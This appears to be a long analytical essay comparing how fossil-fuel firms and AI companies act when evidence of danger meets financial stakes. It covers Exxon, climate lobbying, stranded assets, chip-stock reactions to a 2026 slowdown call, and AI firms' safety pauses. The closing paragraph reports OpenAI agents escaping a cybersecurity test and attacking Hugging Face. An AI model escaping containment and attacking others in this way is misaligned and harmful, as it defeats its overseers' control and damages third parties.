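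Exxon's managers received the forecasts. The scientist James Black gave his 1977 briefing to the company's management committee. A 1982 report with a graph of expected warming, labelled for authorised company use only, circulated widely among managers. We still can't tell whether the executives who later disputed the science believed what they said. When Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said on television in 2005 that the evidence was "not compelling", he might have been lying, or he might have spent years finding reasons to doubt a conclusion that would have ruined his business.

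Exxon also published some of its forecasts. Five of the 12 documents containing them were scientific papers that anyone could read, and academics had helped to build most of the company's models. Forcing Exxon to publish its research would therefore have achieved less than one might expect, because most voters and investors don't read papers on climate modelling and were much more likely to hear the chief executive.

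The dates suggest that owning oil was not enough to make Exxon deny the danger. All seven internal memos with forecasts date from 1977 to 1985, when the company already had enormous oil interests. The memo about emphasising uncertainty came in 1988, the year Hansen presented his forecasts to Congress. Exxon didn't suddenly have more to lose, but a government response had become more likely. A company may be quite open about a danger until somebody proposes to act on it, because the expected cost of an admission rises with the chance of action. If an admission would lead to $50 billion in lost sales if acted on, its expected cost is $500 million when the chance of action is 1 per cent and $10 billion when it is 20 per cent.

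But this is one company's history, and other things changed in those years too. To find out whether financial exposure affects conduct more generally, we need to compare companies that had different amounts to lose.

### Did companies with more at stake lobby harder?

In 2009, the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited the country's greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold permits for what they emitted. The bill failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago.

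Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, used two sets of prices to infer how a United States climate bill would affect each company, rather than asking the companies, which often exaggerate what a law will cost them. The price of bets on whether the bill would become law gave a running estimate of its chances. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from Meng's research group emLab in California, explains that he and Rode then checked whether each company's shares rose or fell when the bill became more likely to pass.

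For example, suppose the bill's chances rise from 40 to 50 per cent, and an airline's shares fall by 0.5 per cent for no other apparent reason. A rise from zero to 100 per cent would be ten times as large, so the bill would probably reduce the airline's value by about 5 per cent. Meng's earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, used this kind of calculation to estimate that the bill would have cut the value of listed companies by $150 billion, with larger losses in industries that emit a lot of carbon.

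Meng and Rode then matched these estimates with lobbying records. The more investors expected the bill to change a company's value, the more the company tended to spend on lobbying, a statistically significant relationship according to climatechange.ie's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*. Companies that expected to lose also got more influence for their money than companies that expected to gain. For both groups, according to emLab, each additional dollar achieved less than the one before.

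Meng and Rode modelled the contest between the two sides and calculated that all this lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points (from 55 to 42 per cent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*). They estimated the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion of climate damage.

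The link between exposure and spending is better supported than the 13-point estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions about how lobbying works. Meng and Rode had no lobbying records for private companies or campaign groups, although listed companies accounted for about 86 per cent of the spending. McMahon points out in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that they also couldn't be sure how much other events, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, hurt the bill's chances.

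More recent lobbying figures fit the same pattern. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) estimates that listed American companies spend an average of $267,000 a year on lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 on lobbying for it. The opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses, while the supporters develop more green technology. All these companies could read the same published climate science, so differences in evidence are unlikely to explain the split. But this correlation doesn't establish that the companies' investments shaped their positions, because people who doubt climate change may also be more likely to choose to run a coal company.

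A company can also lobby against a law while accepting the evidence behind it. Among the expected losers, McMahon lists the delivery company FedEx and the aircraft maker Boeing as the biggest spenders, at $35.84 million and $27.74 million. Either could have accepted the climate science and still opposed a law that would make fuel more expensive. The lobbying studies therefore show that exposure affects whether companies support costly action, but they don't measure whether it affects what companies believe.

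### Oil fields against beach houses

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car factories, and owners of assets that climate change could destroy, such as coastal property and fisheries. Policies that protect one group's assets tend to reduce the value of the other's, so both groups have a reason to lobby.

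Winning one fight over climate policy can make the next easier to win, because valuable assets give their owners money for lobbying and make politicians reluctant to harm them. If a government delays climate policy for ten years, oil companies keep their wealth and influence, while floods may make some coastal landowners poorer. A strong climate policy would have the opposite effect, so the next policy would face weaker opposition. Colgan and colleagues expect the fight to become fiercer as each group starts to fear losing its assets altogether. They call this "existential politics".

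By one account, until the mid-1990s oil companies and others with similar interests could avoid a fight over emissions cuts simply by casting doubt on the science. Environmentalists were pushing for cuts, but most people with vulnerable property didn't realise they had anything to lose. Denial was meant to keep them from finding out that they should be worried, and it could work just as well whether or not the executives believed it.

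The owners of vulnerable property have since begun to organise. Californian crab fishermen sued 30 fossil-fuel companies in 2018 over damage to their fisheries, and the ski resort of Whistler demanded compensation from Canada's oil industry. The consumer goods company Unilever estimated in 2015 that climate change was costing it €300 million a year by disrupting its supplies.

The theory explains a lot, but it may be too flexible to test. Exxon has supported a modest carbon tax, which looks like a counterexample, but Colgan and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid more expensive rules. If both opposing and supporting a tax count as defending oil assets, it is hard to think of anything an oil company could do that would contradict the theory. Many investors also own both assets that contribute to climate change and assets that are threatened by it, and an oil rig in a hurricane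 zone is both.

Colgan and colleagues accept that factors besides investment matter. Norway is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, the company that runs the coal mine and power plants employs 8,000 people, and the town also venerates the patron saint of miners. A resident who calls climate change a hoax might be protecting a job, but might also be defending the town's only way of life. Green adds in a later book, *Existential Politics* (2025), that the owners of green assets, such as wind farms, are still few and politically weak.

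### Why companies build what governments say they will tax

A government may find it easy to announce a carbon tax before a power plant is built, but much harder to impose the tax afterwards. Matthias Kalkuhl, Jan Steckel and Ottmar Edenhofer modelled this problem in *All or Nothing* (2020).

Suppose a coal plant costs $10 billion to build and will earn $12 billion over its life without a carbon tax, or $4 billion with one. If the government announces a tax, an investor who believes the announcement won't build the plant, because she would lose $6 billion.

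If she builds it anyway, the $10 billion has been spent, and the tax would take $8 billion from an existing company with workers and lenders. The owners will lobby hard, and the government may decide the tax isn't worth the trouble. An investor who expects the government to give in will build the plant and make $2 billion. Neither she nor the government needs to doubt the climate science for this to happen.

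In Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer's model, investors find only two policies credible: no carbon tax, or one so high that nobody builds a fossil-fuel plant. They don't believe in a moderate tax that would strand existing plants, because everyone knows the government will be tempted to spare them. This is a theoretical result. Real governments do sometimes close working plants, and they may pay the owners to accept it.

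The hope of compensation has a similar effect, and it isn't unrealistic. Semieniuk and colleagues calculate that most rich countries could cover every investor's loss in their main scenario for no more than 1 to 2 per cent of a year's national income. An investor who expects strong climate policy might still put money into a new oil field because she also expects to be compensated. Others may see her investing, conclude that informed people don't take climate policy seriously, and invest as well, without any plan for getting their money back.

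Heavy investment in oil doesn't prove that investors have rejected the evidence for climate change. Some may accept it but expect other people to suffer the damage.

### Exxon's late write-downs

A company's accounts should show when its assets have lost value, whatever its executives say in speeches, but accounting rules can give managers a lot of control over the timing. Under American rules, a company must write down a long-lived asset such as a gas field only if the total cash it expects from the field falls below the recorded value. This test counts cash expected in 20 years at its full amount, although it is worth less than the same amount today.

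Suppose a company records a gas field at $10 billion and expects it to bring in $11 billion over 20 years. The company doesn't have to reduce the recorded value, even if a buyer would pay only $6 billion for the field today. But if it lowers its forecast of gas prices a little and now expects only $9.5 billion, which is less than the recorded value, it must reduce that value to what the field would sell for and report a loss of $4 billion or more. Managers who want to avoid that loss have a strong reason to stay optimistic about gas prices.

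Exxon agreed in 2009 to buy XTO Energy, an American gas producer, for about $41 billion including debt. Gas prices then fell and stayed low. Several of Exxon's rivals took large write-downs when oil prices collapsed between 2014 and 2016, but Exxon did not take one until early 2017, when it reported a write-down of about $2 billion, mostly on American gas. In November 2020, it announced that it would write down another $17 billion to $20 billion, again mostly on gas properties.

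Exxon had bought XTO with its own shares a decade earlier. The write-down cost no cash, but it made Exxon admit that it had overpaid. The delay fits the evidence that people are reluctant to give up on a decision they have had to defend. It also fits an honest belief that gas prices would recover, which accounting rules allow a company to hold for a long time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated how Exxon valued its assets and closed the case in 2018 without taking action.

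The write-downs are also weak evidence about climate change. Gas was cheap mainly because American companies had learned to produce so much from shale, and the pandemic had reduced demand for energy in 2020. The case still shows that a company can delay recording bad news in its accounts for years, even when the price of its product is published daily.

### Was it really about stranded assets?

Organised climate denial began well before most people had heard that climate change could leave assets stranded. The think tank Carbon Tracker brought the idea of unburnable carbon to investors' attention in 2011, more than 20 years after Exxon's 1988 memo about emphasising uncertainty. If executives weren't thinking about stranded reserves in 1988, fear of losing them can't explain what they did.

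Five of Exxon's studies between 1982 and 2005 contained estimates from which Supran and colleagues could calculate a carbon budget, so Exxon could have calculated one too and compared it with its reserves. But nothing in those studies shows that anyone at the company did so and was alarmed by the result.

Fear for future sales is a simpler explanation than fear of losing the value of existing reserves. A large oil company typically owns enough reserves for perhaps 10 to 15 years of production. In 1988, it could have expected to sell most of them before any climate treaty had much effect. A treaty threatened sales of the oil it hadn't found yet and the growth its shareholders were hoping for. FedEx and Boeing spent heavily on lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill even though they had no oil reserves to lose.

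None of these studies separates the effect of future sales from that of money already spent. The share prices that Meng and Rode used reflect all the profits investors expect, whether from an existing refinery or from one a company might build in 2030. Semieniuk and colleagues also measured lost profits rather than past spending. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare companies that expected the same future profits but had already spent different amounts to get them. The fossil-fuel evidence so far supports the claim that people resist when they have a lot to lose, but gives much less support to the narrower claim that sunk costs make them resist.

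Some investors with large investments in oil also wanted more openness about climate change. In May 2017, against the board's advice, the owners of about 62 per cent of Exxon's voted shares supported a proposal that the company report on how limiting warming to 2°C would affect its business. That year, institutional investors with $22 trillion of assets wrote to the governments of the G20, a group of large economies, asking them to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement. Colgan and colleagues report that the investors described limiting climate change as essential to protecting their investments.

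Both groups were exposed to oil, but a large pension fund also owns shares in farms, insurers and buildings near the sea. It can lose money on its Exxon shares and still gain overall if its other investments avoid climate damage. It can also sell the Exxon shares if the report is bad enough, which Exxon's managers cannot do with the company's oil fields.

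## Would a slowdown strand AI data centres as climate policy strands oil fields?

A slowdown would probably strand data centres less than a strict climate policy would strand oil fields. If developers stopped training new models, the same chips could keep running existing ones for paying customers. An oil field has no such second use, because the harm comes from burning the oil. The companies with the most to lose from a slowdown are those that supply new data centres. Share prices moved in roughly that pattern when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026.

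### Chips age and oil doesn't

An oil well or a power plant can run for decades, but newer, faster chips usually make an AI chip uneconomic to run within a few years. The building around it and the power supply last much longer.

A temporary stop costs the owner of AI chips more than the owner of an oil field. Suppose one company owns oil worth $100 million and another owns chips that will earn $20 million a year for five years, and a government stops both for a year. The oil company sells the same oil a year later, and at an interest rate of 8 per cent the wait costs it about $7 million. The chip company loses the full $20 million for that year, because its chips age whether or not they run.

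A permanent limit is worse for the oil company, at least if it comes with some warning. With five years' notice, the chips would have earned everything their owner had hoped for by the time the limit took effect, while an oil company with 15 years of reserves would still lose most of them. A gradual slowdown would therefore do little to reduce the value of chips already running. It would mainly reduce sales of the chips that would have replaced or added to them.

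BofA Global Research, the research arm of Bank of America, expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend about $795 billion on capital projects in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). If they only repeated their 2026 spending in 2027, their suppliers and builders would miss about $285 billion in expected sales, more than a quarter of BofA's forecast for that year, but no existing data centre would have to close. Oil companies have future growth to lose too, but a carbon budget also takes away the value of fuel they already own.

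The two industries also differ in how much of the harm their owners would share. Most damage from burning oil falls on other people, much of it long after the company has sold the oil. Some damage from AI, such as the harm from fake images, also falls mostly on others. But if a developer lost control of a system that went on to attack banks and power grids, the owners of data centres would suffer along with everyone else, perhaps before their chips had worn out. That gives them a reason to accept limits, which oil companies never had. Only owners who think such a disaster is likely have this reason, though, and even they would rather someone else paid to prevent it.

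### Could the data centres do something else?

Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that existing models could continue to serve customers during a training pause (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*). One of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth.

AI chips already do a lot of inference, which means running trained models. In early October, Nvidia said that its Blackwell chips were running a fast version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can produce text up to eight times as fast as the standard version. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* pointed out that training had driven Nvidia's revenue for the past two years, and that inference would have to keep growing to justify the company's valuation of nearly $6 trillion. It also noted that a faster service might need fewer chips for each request. Demand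 for inference chips could therefore grow more slowly than the number of requests.

Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Anthropic's computing costs gives an idea of how much capacity would need a new use in a slowdown. If the company gave customers everything it now uses for training, research and internal work, it would have about three and a half times as much computing to sell as it does now. It could find buyers for some of the extra capacity, and some of the internal work would continue during a pause. But if every developer stopped training at once, they would all be looking for extra customers, and the price of computing would fall.

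A data centre can stay busy and still lose its owner money. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build, and the owner expects it to bring in $2.5 billion a year after running costs, or $15 billion over six years. If a glut of computing cuts that to $1.2 billion a year, the total falls to $7.2 billion. The owner should keep the data centre open, since $1.2 billion a year is better than nothing, but won't recover the cost of building it.

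The industry could not easily absorb a fall like that. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan analysts that AI companies will need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify $5 trillion of investment over five years. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. Investors are counting on better models to bring in most of the missing revenue, and companies could not build those models during a long training pause.

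Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that Congress turn data centres stranded by a financial crash into a public cloud. The chips could then do useful work even if no company could profit from them. Data centres stranded by a safety finding would also need a new use. A public cloud wouldn't necessarily help the original owners, because he opposes bailing out AI companies and thinks any relief should give the public something in return, such as shares.

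A developer that switches its chips from training to running old models can later switch them back, whereas a power company can't restart a coal plant it has demolished. This makes a training pause easier to accept, because the developer loses some months of training but can resume later. It also makes the pause harder to enforce. An outside observer can see whether a coal plant is running, but a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are answering customers or training a forbidden model.

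### Pausing, delaying and withdrawing

A training pause is like a ban on looking for new oil. Existing fields keep pumping, their owners save the money they would have spent on exploration, and the companies that rent out drilling rigs lose their customers. The AI developer would still lose something, because investors have paid for models that would arrive late or never.

A delayed release is more like a new oil field that opens late. The developer has already paid for most of the training and must wait for the income, but it can use the data centre capacity to run older models in the meantime. OpenAI was selling the fast version of GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the news that it had shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

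If a developer withdraws a deployed system, it loses revenue at once, as an oil company would if it had to close a working field. The data centre may still be useful, because its chips can run an older version or a rival's model. The comparison with stranded oil fits best if governments ban every model above a certain level of capability. The chips could then run only weaker models, and customers might not pay much for those. Even so, the owner would have something to sell, unlike the owner of a coal mine that has to close.

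### What happened to share prices on 14 September?

Amodei published his essay calling for slower development on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and Altman soon agreed. In an interview published the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. American markets next opened on Monday, 14 September.

The chip makers' closing prices below come from 정 (2026), *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, a Korean market report, and SoftBank's from Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. Boursorama's *Amazon et Oracle plombés par les inquiétudes autour de l'IA* provides the figures for Amazon and Oracle. The rest are morning prices from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

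| Company or index | Change on 14 September | When |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI | −10.7% | Tokyo close |
| Marvell | −7.3% | New York close |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies | −5.9% | New York close |
| Intel | −5.6% | New York close |
| Broadcom | −4.8% | New York close |
| AMD | −4.4% | New York close |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | New York close |
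| Oracle | −5.2% | During trading |
| Amazon | −2.0% | During trading |
| Meta | +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Morning |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their morning gains. They are the largest companies in the communication services group of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that group closed up 2.8 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Microsoft's gain can't be checked the same way because Microsoft belongs to the technology group, which also includes the chip makers. The technology group lost 1.7 per cent.

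The S&P 500 fell only 0.5 per cent. Investors were mostly moving money between companies, including from chip makers to software firms. ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday, which sell software to businesses, rose between 4 and 7.4 per cent. Their shares had been falling because investors feared that AI companies would take their customers, so a slowdown would give them more time.

### Why might a hyperscaler profit from a slowdown?

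Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." Their revenue could keep growing while their capital expenditure fell. After the pandemic, Amazon similarly cut back on building warehouses while continuing to use the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

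Suppose a cloud company earns $150 billion a year before investment and spends $120 billion of it on new data centres, which leaves $30 billion. If it cuts that spending to $40 billion, it has $110 billion left. Even if the slowdown also reduced its earnings by $20 billion, it would have $90 billion left, three times as much as before. The $80 billion it no longer spends would have gone to companies like Nvidia.

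The gain is limited because a hyperscaler must still pay for the leases it has signed, including those that haven't begun. Its existing chips will also wear out or become obsolete in a few years, and it would then have to buy more or let its cloud business shrink. In the note that Boursorama quoted, Bank of America expected slower model development to improve cash flow in the short term, but thought it might reduce revenue and push customers towards open models, which anyone can download and run.

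Luria's theory also doesn't explain why Amazon's shares fell, since Amazon is one of the biggest spenders and has done this before. The technology analyst Dan Ives, whom Roytburg also quoted, suggested that a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would let Meta and other model developers catch up. This fits the gains at Alphabet and Meta, which build their own leading models, and the fall at Amazon, which relies heavily on Anthropic as a customer. Oracle relies on OpenAI in the same way, so it would be one of the first to suffer if OpenAI needed less computing power.

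Alphabet may have had another reason to welcome a slowdown. The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) reported that its shares fell 13 per cent on 29 October, their worst day on record, after weak advertising sales added to fears that AI would damage its search business. If investors already had that fear in September, they would have seen slower progress in AI as some protection for the business that earns Alphabet most of its money.

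### Was the slowdown call really the cause?

Investors had other worries on 14 September. Oil rose 1 per cent to $105.68 a barrel after attacks on Saudi energy sites. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2023, and traders saw a 90 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today, which tends to hurt technology companies most.

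But higher rates should have hurt software companies too, and their shares rose. The next day's trading is an even better test. On 15 September, American crude oil jumped 4.4 per cent and the ten-year yield reached 5.04 per cent, its highest since 2007, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026). The S&P 500 fell about as much as it had on Monday. Yet finanzen.ch's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reported gains of 0.6 per cent for Nvidia and between 1.3 and 4.3 per cent for Qualcomm, AMD and Marvell. If oil and interest rates had caused Monday's fall in chip shares, they should have caused another on Tuesday. Some buyers may just have been looking for a bargain, but the slowdown call is the more likely explanation for most of Monday's fall.

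The call is harder to separate from Altman's remarks about going public. A developer that raises less money can buy fewer chips, so his decision could have hurt chip makers even if nobody had mentioned slowing down.

SoftBank is the clearest case. Its shares had fallen 13 per cent on 26 June, when reports suggested only that OpenAI might delay its listing, according to IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026). The September fall was smaller, so the delay alone could explain it. *SoftBank-Aktie unter Druck* (2026), a German market report, named Altman's decision as the trigger. The listing mattered a lot to SoftBank, which expected to have invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI by October for a stake of around 13 per cent, and which has to report any change in that stake's value in its quarterly profit.

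SoftBank's lenders, who mainly need the company to survive, seem to have been less nervous than its shareholders. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company secured more than the $10 billion it sought.

### Many investors didn't believe it

The fall in chip shares also reflects how likely investors thought a slowdown was, and many thought it unlikely. Luria noted that the developers had not announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that he would worry if companies cancelled orders or construction deals, but had so far heard only talk. The same day, President Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax and played down the need for regulation, which made a compulsory slowdown look less likely.

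The damage from a real slowdown could therefore be much larger than 5.9 per cent. If a slowdown would halve the value of chip companies, a fall of 5.9 per cent means investors raised their estimate of its probability by about 12 percentage points. If it would reduce their value by only a fifth, the same fall means a rise of about 30 points. We can't determine from share prices alone which is closer to the truth. Meng and Rode avoided this problem with the American climate bill because they had a separate estimate of its chances from betting odds.

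Some investors even thought stricter safety rules would help. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that a credible safety framework would make long-term AI investments easier to finance. This could be true of rules that reassure customers and prevent accidents without reducing how much computing customers buy. It is much less plausible for a limit on training, which would directly reduce how much they buy.

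### How long did the fall last?

The chip makers' shares had recovered within days. On 17 September, Intel rose 10 per cent during trading to its highest price in more than two months, while AMD gained 7 per cent and Nvidia 3 per cent, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates the day before, as almost everyone expected, and bond yields had fallen slightly. Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya had also told clients on 15 September that he saw no slowing in chip orders.

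By 22 September, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had closed at a record two days running, about 4 per cent above its level on the 14th. The Standard's *Nasdaq reaches record high close, AI stocks rally* attributed the rally to chip makers and the popularity of Meta's new AI assistant. Amodei hadn't retracted anything, and had repeated his call on 15 September, the day the chip makers' shares began to rise again.

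The simplest explanation for the recovery is that investors decided no slowdown was coming. They might instead have concluded that a slowdown would do chip makers little harm, but analysts mostly reassured them that orders would hold up rather than discussing what would happen if orders fell.

OpenAI's own decisions caused no obvious lasting damage either. The Nasdaq fell 0.9 per cent on 28 September, when news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests. *OpenAI streicht KI-Modell nach gescheiterten Sicherheitstests* (Heizereder, 2026) cites the Associated Press, which attributed the fall to Trump's rejection of an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and to oil rising above $100. Ten-year yields also reached a 19-year high of 5.24 per cent. Nvidia's shares rose on 1 October and on the next two trading days, reaching $237 on 5 October, about 12 per cent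 higher than on 14 September.

We would expect this if investors saw the decision as a delayed release. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and still needed chips to run it. But OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so we can't observe its loss from giving up the sales.

OpenAI announced a pause in part of its training on 18 August, five days after the S&P 500 reached a record. By 22 September, the index was within half a per cent of that record. Nvidia's shares rose about 23 per cent from a low in late July to early October, a period that included the training pause, the slowdown call and the shelved model. A two-month gain could easily include a bad day or two in August, and Nvidia had other reasons to rise. Still, the gain suggests that a temporary pause at one developer does not seriously threaten the company that sells chips to nearly all of them.

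### Who loses when the building stops?

Financing worries have moved chip shares more than safety warnings have. In October, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell about 15.7 per cent over eight trading days, its longest losing run since 2008, because investors feared that higher interest rates would reduce spending on AI. The Business Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* reported that CoreWeave, a neocloud, lost more than a quarter of its value in a week over its $50 billion debt.

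Share prices of large technology companies and their suppliers can also diverge on news unrelated to safety. On 2 November, Amazon rose 4.5 per cent and Alphabet 2 per cent, while Oracle fell 5.5 per cent and CoreWeave 3.4 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *Big Tech Bounces, But AI Infrastructure Stocks Keep Sinking; Oracle Down 5%*. Investors doubted whether companies that build AI infrastructure would earn enough to justify the cost. Nvidia rose that day, although in September it had fallen along with other chip makers. Doubts about a builder's debts need not hurt Nvidia as long as somebody keeps buying its chips, but a general slowdown would hurt it even if all its customers were rich.

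The losses in September extended beyond American chip designers. In Asia, the memory makers SK hynix and Kioxia fell about 6 per cent and Samsung 4 per cent. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and many others, lost only about 1 per cent. Industrial companies, some of which sell generators and other equipment to data centres, fell 1.4 per cent and were the second-worst group in the S&P 500.

In Ramzanali's description of a crash, the losses fall in a similar place. He expects hyperscalers to protect themselves by halting construction, especially of data centres that other companies own. Neoclouds and construction firms that depend on this spending would then go out of business. Someone else could buy a failed neocloud's chips cheaply and run them at a profit. The neocloud's owners and perhaps its lenders would bear the loss even though the data centre stayed open.

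A warning about future AI can therefore cost one company money and benefit another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the fears of disaster as totally unfounded, while Microsoft executives joined the call for some kind of pause, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both positions match what happened to their companies' shares that Monday. But Microsoft's executives had spoken before anyone knew how its shares would react, and Huang may sincerely believe that the danger is exaggerated. OpenAI's position is harder to explain by financial interest, since Altman supported the slowdown even though the company still had to raise money from investors.

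## What have AI companies done when evidence of danger met financial commitments?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paused training or held back a model over safety, even though delays cost them money. This is evidence that companies with a lot to lose sometimes act on danger. But earlier, OpenAI had reinstated a chief executive its board had fired, and Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause. No company in the cases below withdrew a model that customers were already using, which would usually have been the most expensive step.

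### The week OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to act against investors' wishes because a non-profit controlled OpenAI and their duty was to the non-profit's mission. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

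After OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as CEO, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

OpenAI's board never said that a model was dangerous, though people often cite Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement as a case of financial interests being put ahead of safety. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the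 board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, but her complaint was that the board couldn't rely on what he told it.

The case is better evidence about who has the power to act than about who will admit danger. The directors could legally overrule everyone with a financial stake, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, who stood to lose a share sale. Employees may also have signed the letter because they liked Altman, found the board's explanation inadequate, or feared that the company would collapse. About nine in ten signed, so comparing employees who held many shares with those who held none can't show much about whether money was the reason.

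### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how much harm they could help cause, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Under the policy, Anthropic would not release a model that was too risky until the safeguards were ready.

In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define the fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it built a model that needed ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its testers had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later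 added that the current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had also promised in 2023.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes critics' charges that Anthropic also quietly dropped commitments to plan for pauses and to protect its models strongly against insiders. Then, in February 2026, the company removed its pledge to pause. Under the new version, it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

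The promise had become far more expensive to keep. Anthropic's revenue in all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In 2025, it took in that much about every three days. Anthropic could have kept selling its existing models during a pause on new ones, but its much larger valuation now depended mostly on models it had yet to build.

Anthropic does not seem to have decided that AI was safer than it had thought. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use Claude Opus 4 to make a more dangerous version of the flu. Amodei kept warning of catastrophe after the company dropped the pledge. If money mattered here, it affected what Anthropic was willing to do but not its stated beliefs.

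Fear of competitors explains the change at least as well, since the new condition mentions them. According to the newsletter The State of AI, Coxon, the researcher who quit in September, told The Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. A company could also have learned since 2023 that its original rules were badly designed. This explanation would be more convincing if some revisions had made the policy stricter, but critics naturally list the ones that loosened it.

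Anthropic did accept some losses. Also in February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War declared it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

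Anthropic risked losing customers over a principle in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. Refusing the government cost it sales but left it free to build the next model, while a pause would have put that model at risk but kept the sales. This suggests that Anthropic cares most about staying at the frontier, which both its investors and its own theory of safety require.

### Nvidia calls the danger unfounded

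Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed fears of an AI disaster in September 2026. He also said that companies had made tremendous strides in defending against cyberattacks, the Los Angeles Times reported. His dismissal fits the claim that financial stakes make companies less willing to admit danger, since Nvidia could lose money if AI development slowed.

Huang's dismissal of the danger is still weak evidence of financial influence, because he wasn't responding to a test result about one of Nvidia's products and may have been sincere. Nvidia has since ousted him over his private life, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. His successor will have the same business interest but may not share his opinions. If Nvidia keeps dismissing the danger in the same terms, that interest would be a better explanation than Huang's personal view.

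### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then looked for other cases and found more agents that had escaped containment.

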